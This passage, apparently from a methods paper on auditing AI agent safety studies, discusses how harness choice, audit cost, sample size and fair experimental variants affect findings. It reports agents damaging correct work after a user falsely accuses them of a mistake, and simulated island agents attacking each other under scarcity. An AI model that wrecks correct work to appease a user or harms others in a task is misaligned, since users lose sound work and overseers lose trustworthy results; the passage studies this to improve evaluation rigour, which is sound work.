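The pairing of model and harness seems to affect conduct. The best and worst harnesses differed by 4.8 points in how often agents handled a case correctly, averaged over the four models in Huyut's bank. The gap was 11.5 points for one Qwen model, enough to move that model from first place to last, while the harness made no detectable difference for one DeepSeek model. The test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

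*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Grok 4.5's damage rate rose from 27.3% in one harness to 43.1% in another, while MiniMax-M3's fell by 7 to 12 percentage points in the alternative harnesses. A model with a stable style can therefore still behave differently in a particular harness when something is at stake, so evidence of stable traits does not justify using only one harness in a safety study.

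### The cost of an audit

A common objection is that small teams can't afford all this. On the island, one run takes up to 120 model calls (four agents for 30 rounds). The whole procedure would cost roughly this much:

| Check | New runs | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, failure counts, scripted agents, checklist | 0 | 0 |
| Scarce and plentiful conditions again | 50 | 6,000 |
| Scarce island with private food stores | 25 | 3,000 |
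| Six choices in random combinations | 192 | 23,040 |
| Second harness, both conditions | 50 | 6,000 |

The total is about 38,000 calls, close to the 32,000 that Downes and colleagues used for their naming games. But it is about 16 times as many calls as the original 20 runs used, which would be a serious burden if each run took hours on a real computer. Ye and colleagues answer that a team can make a weaker claim and do a smaller audit, as long as it reports what it left untested. Other researchers can then test the rest if the team has published its prompts and logs.

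The objection is stronger for rare behaviour. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs per condition, and few teams can repeat that for dozens of variants. The rest have to rely more on reading individual cases, on scripted agents and on one well-chosen control. They should then claim only that the behaviour occurs, and not rank models by how often it does.

### Whether variants can explain anything away

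Another objection is that a critic can always find some version of an experiment in which the alarming behaviour disappears. Small samples make this easy. Suppose a threat raises misbehaviour from 20% to 35% in every version of a scenario, and a critic tests each version with 20 runs per condition. About four in five versions will show no significant effect. A version counts against the original finding only if the confidence interval for its effect excludes the original effect size, and the interval for a nonsignificant result often includes it.

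A fair variant keeps the situation and the agents' instructions the same in substance, and the critic should be able to defend it before seeing the results. If the critic adds "never attack anyone" to the island's rules and the attacks stop, the agents have followed a new instruction. That is useful to know, but it does not show that the original attacks were an artefact. The player prompt in the naming game was not a fair variant either, because it contradicted the original paper.

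The same freedom lets a researcher get an alarming result by trying versions until one produces it. With 20 comparisons and no real effect, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 64%. Both sides can avoid the problem by agreeing on the variants in advance and publishing all the results. If scarcity raised attacks in 60 of 64 combinations, critics would find it hard to dismiss the finding because of the other four, but if it raised them in only four, the team could no longer say that scarcity makes agents violent.
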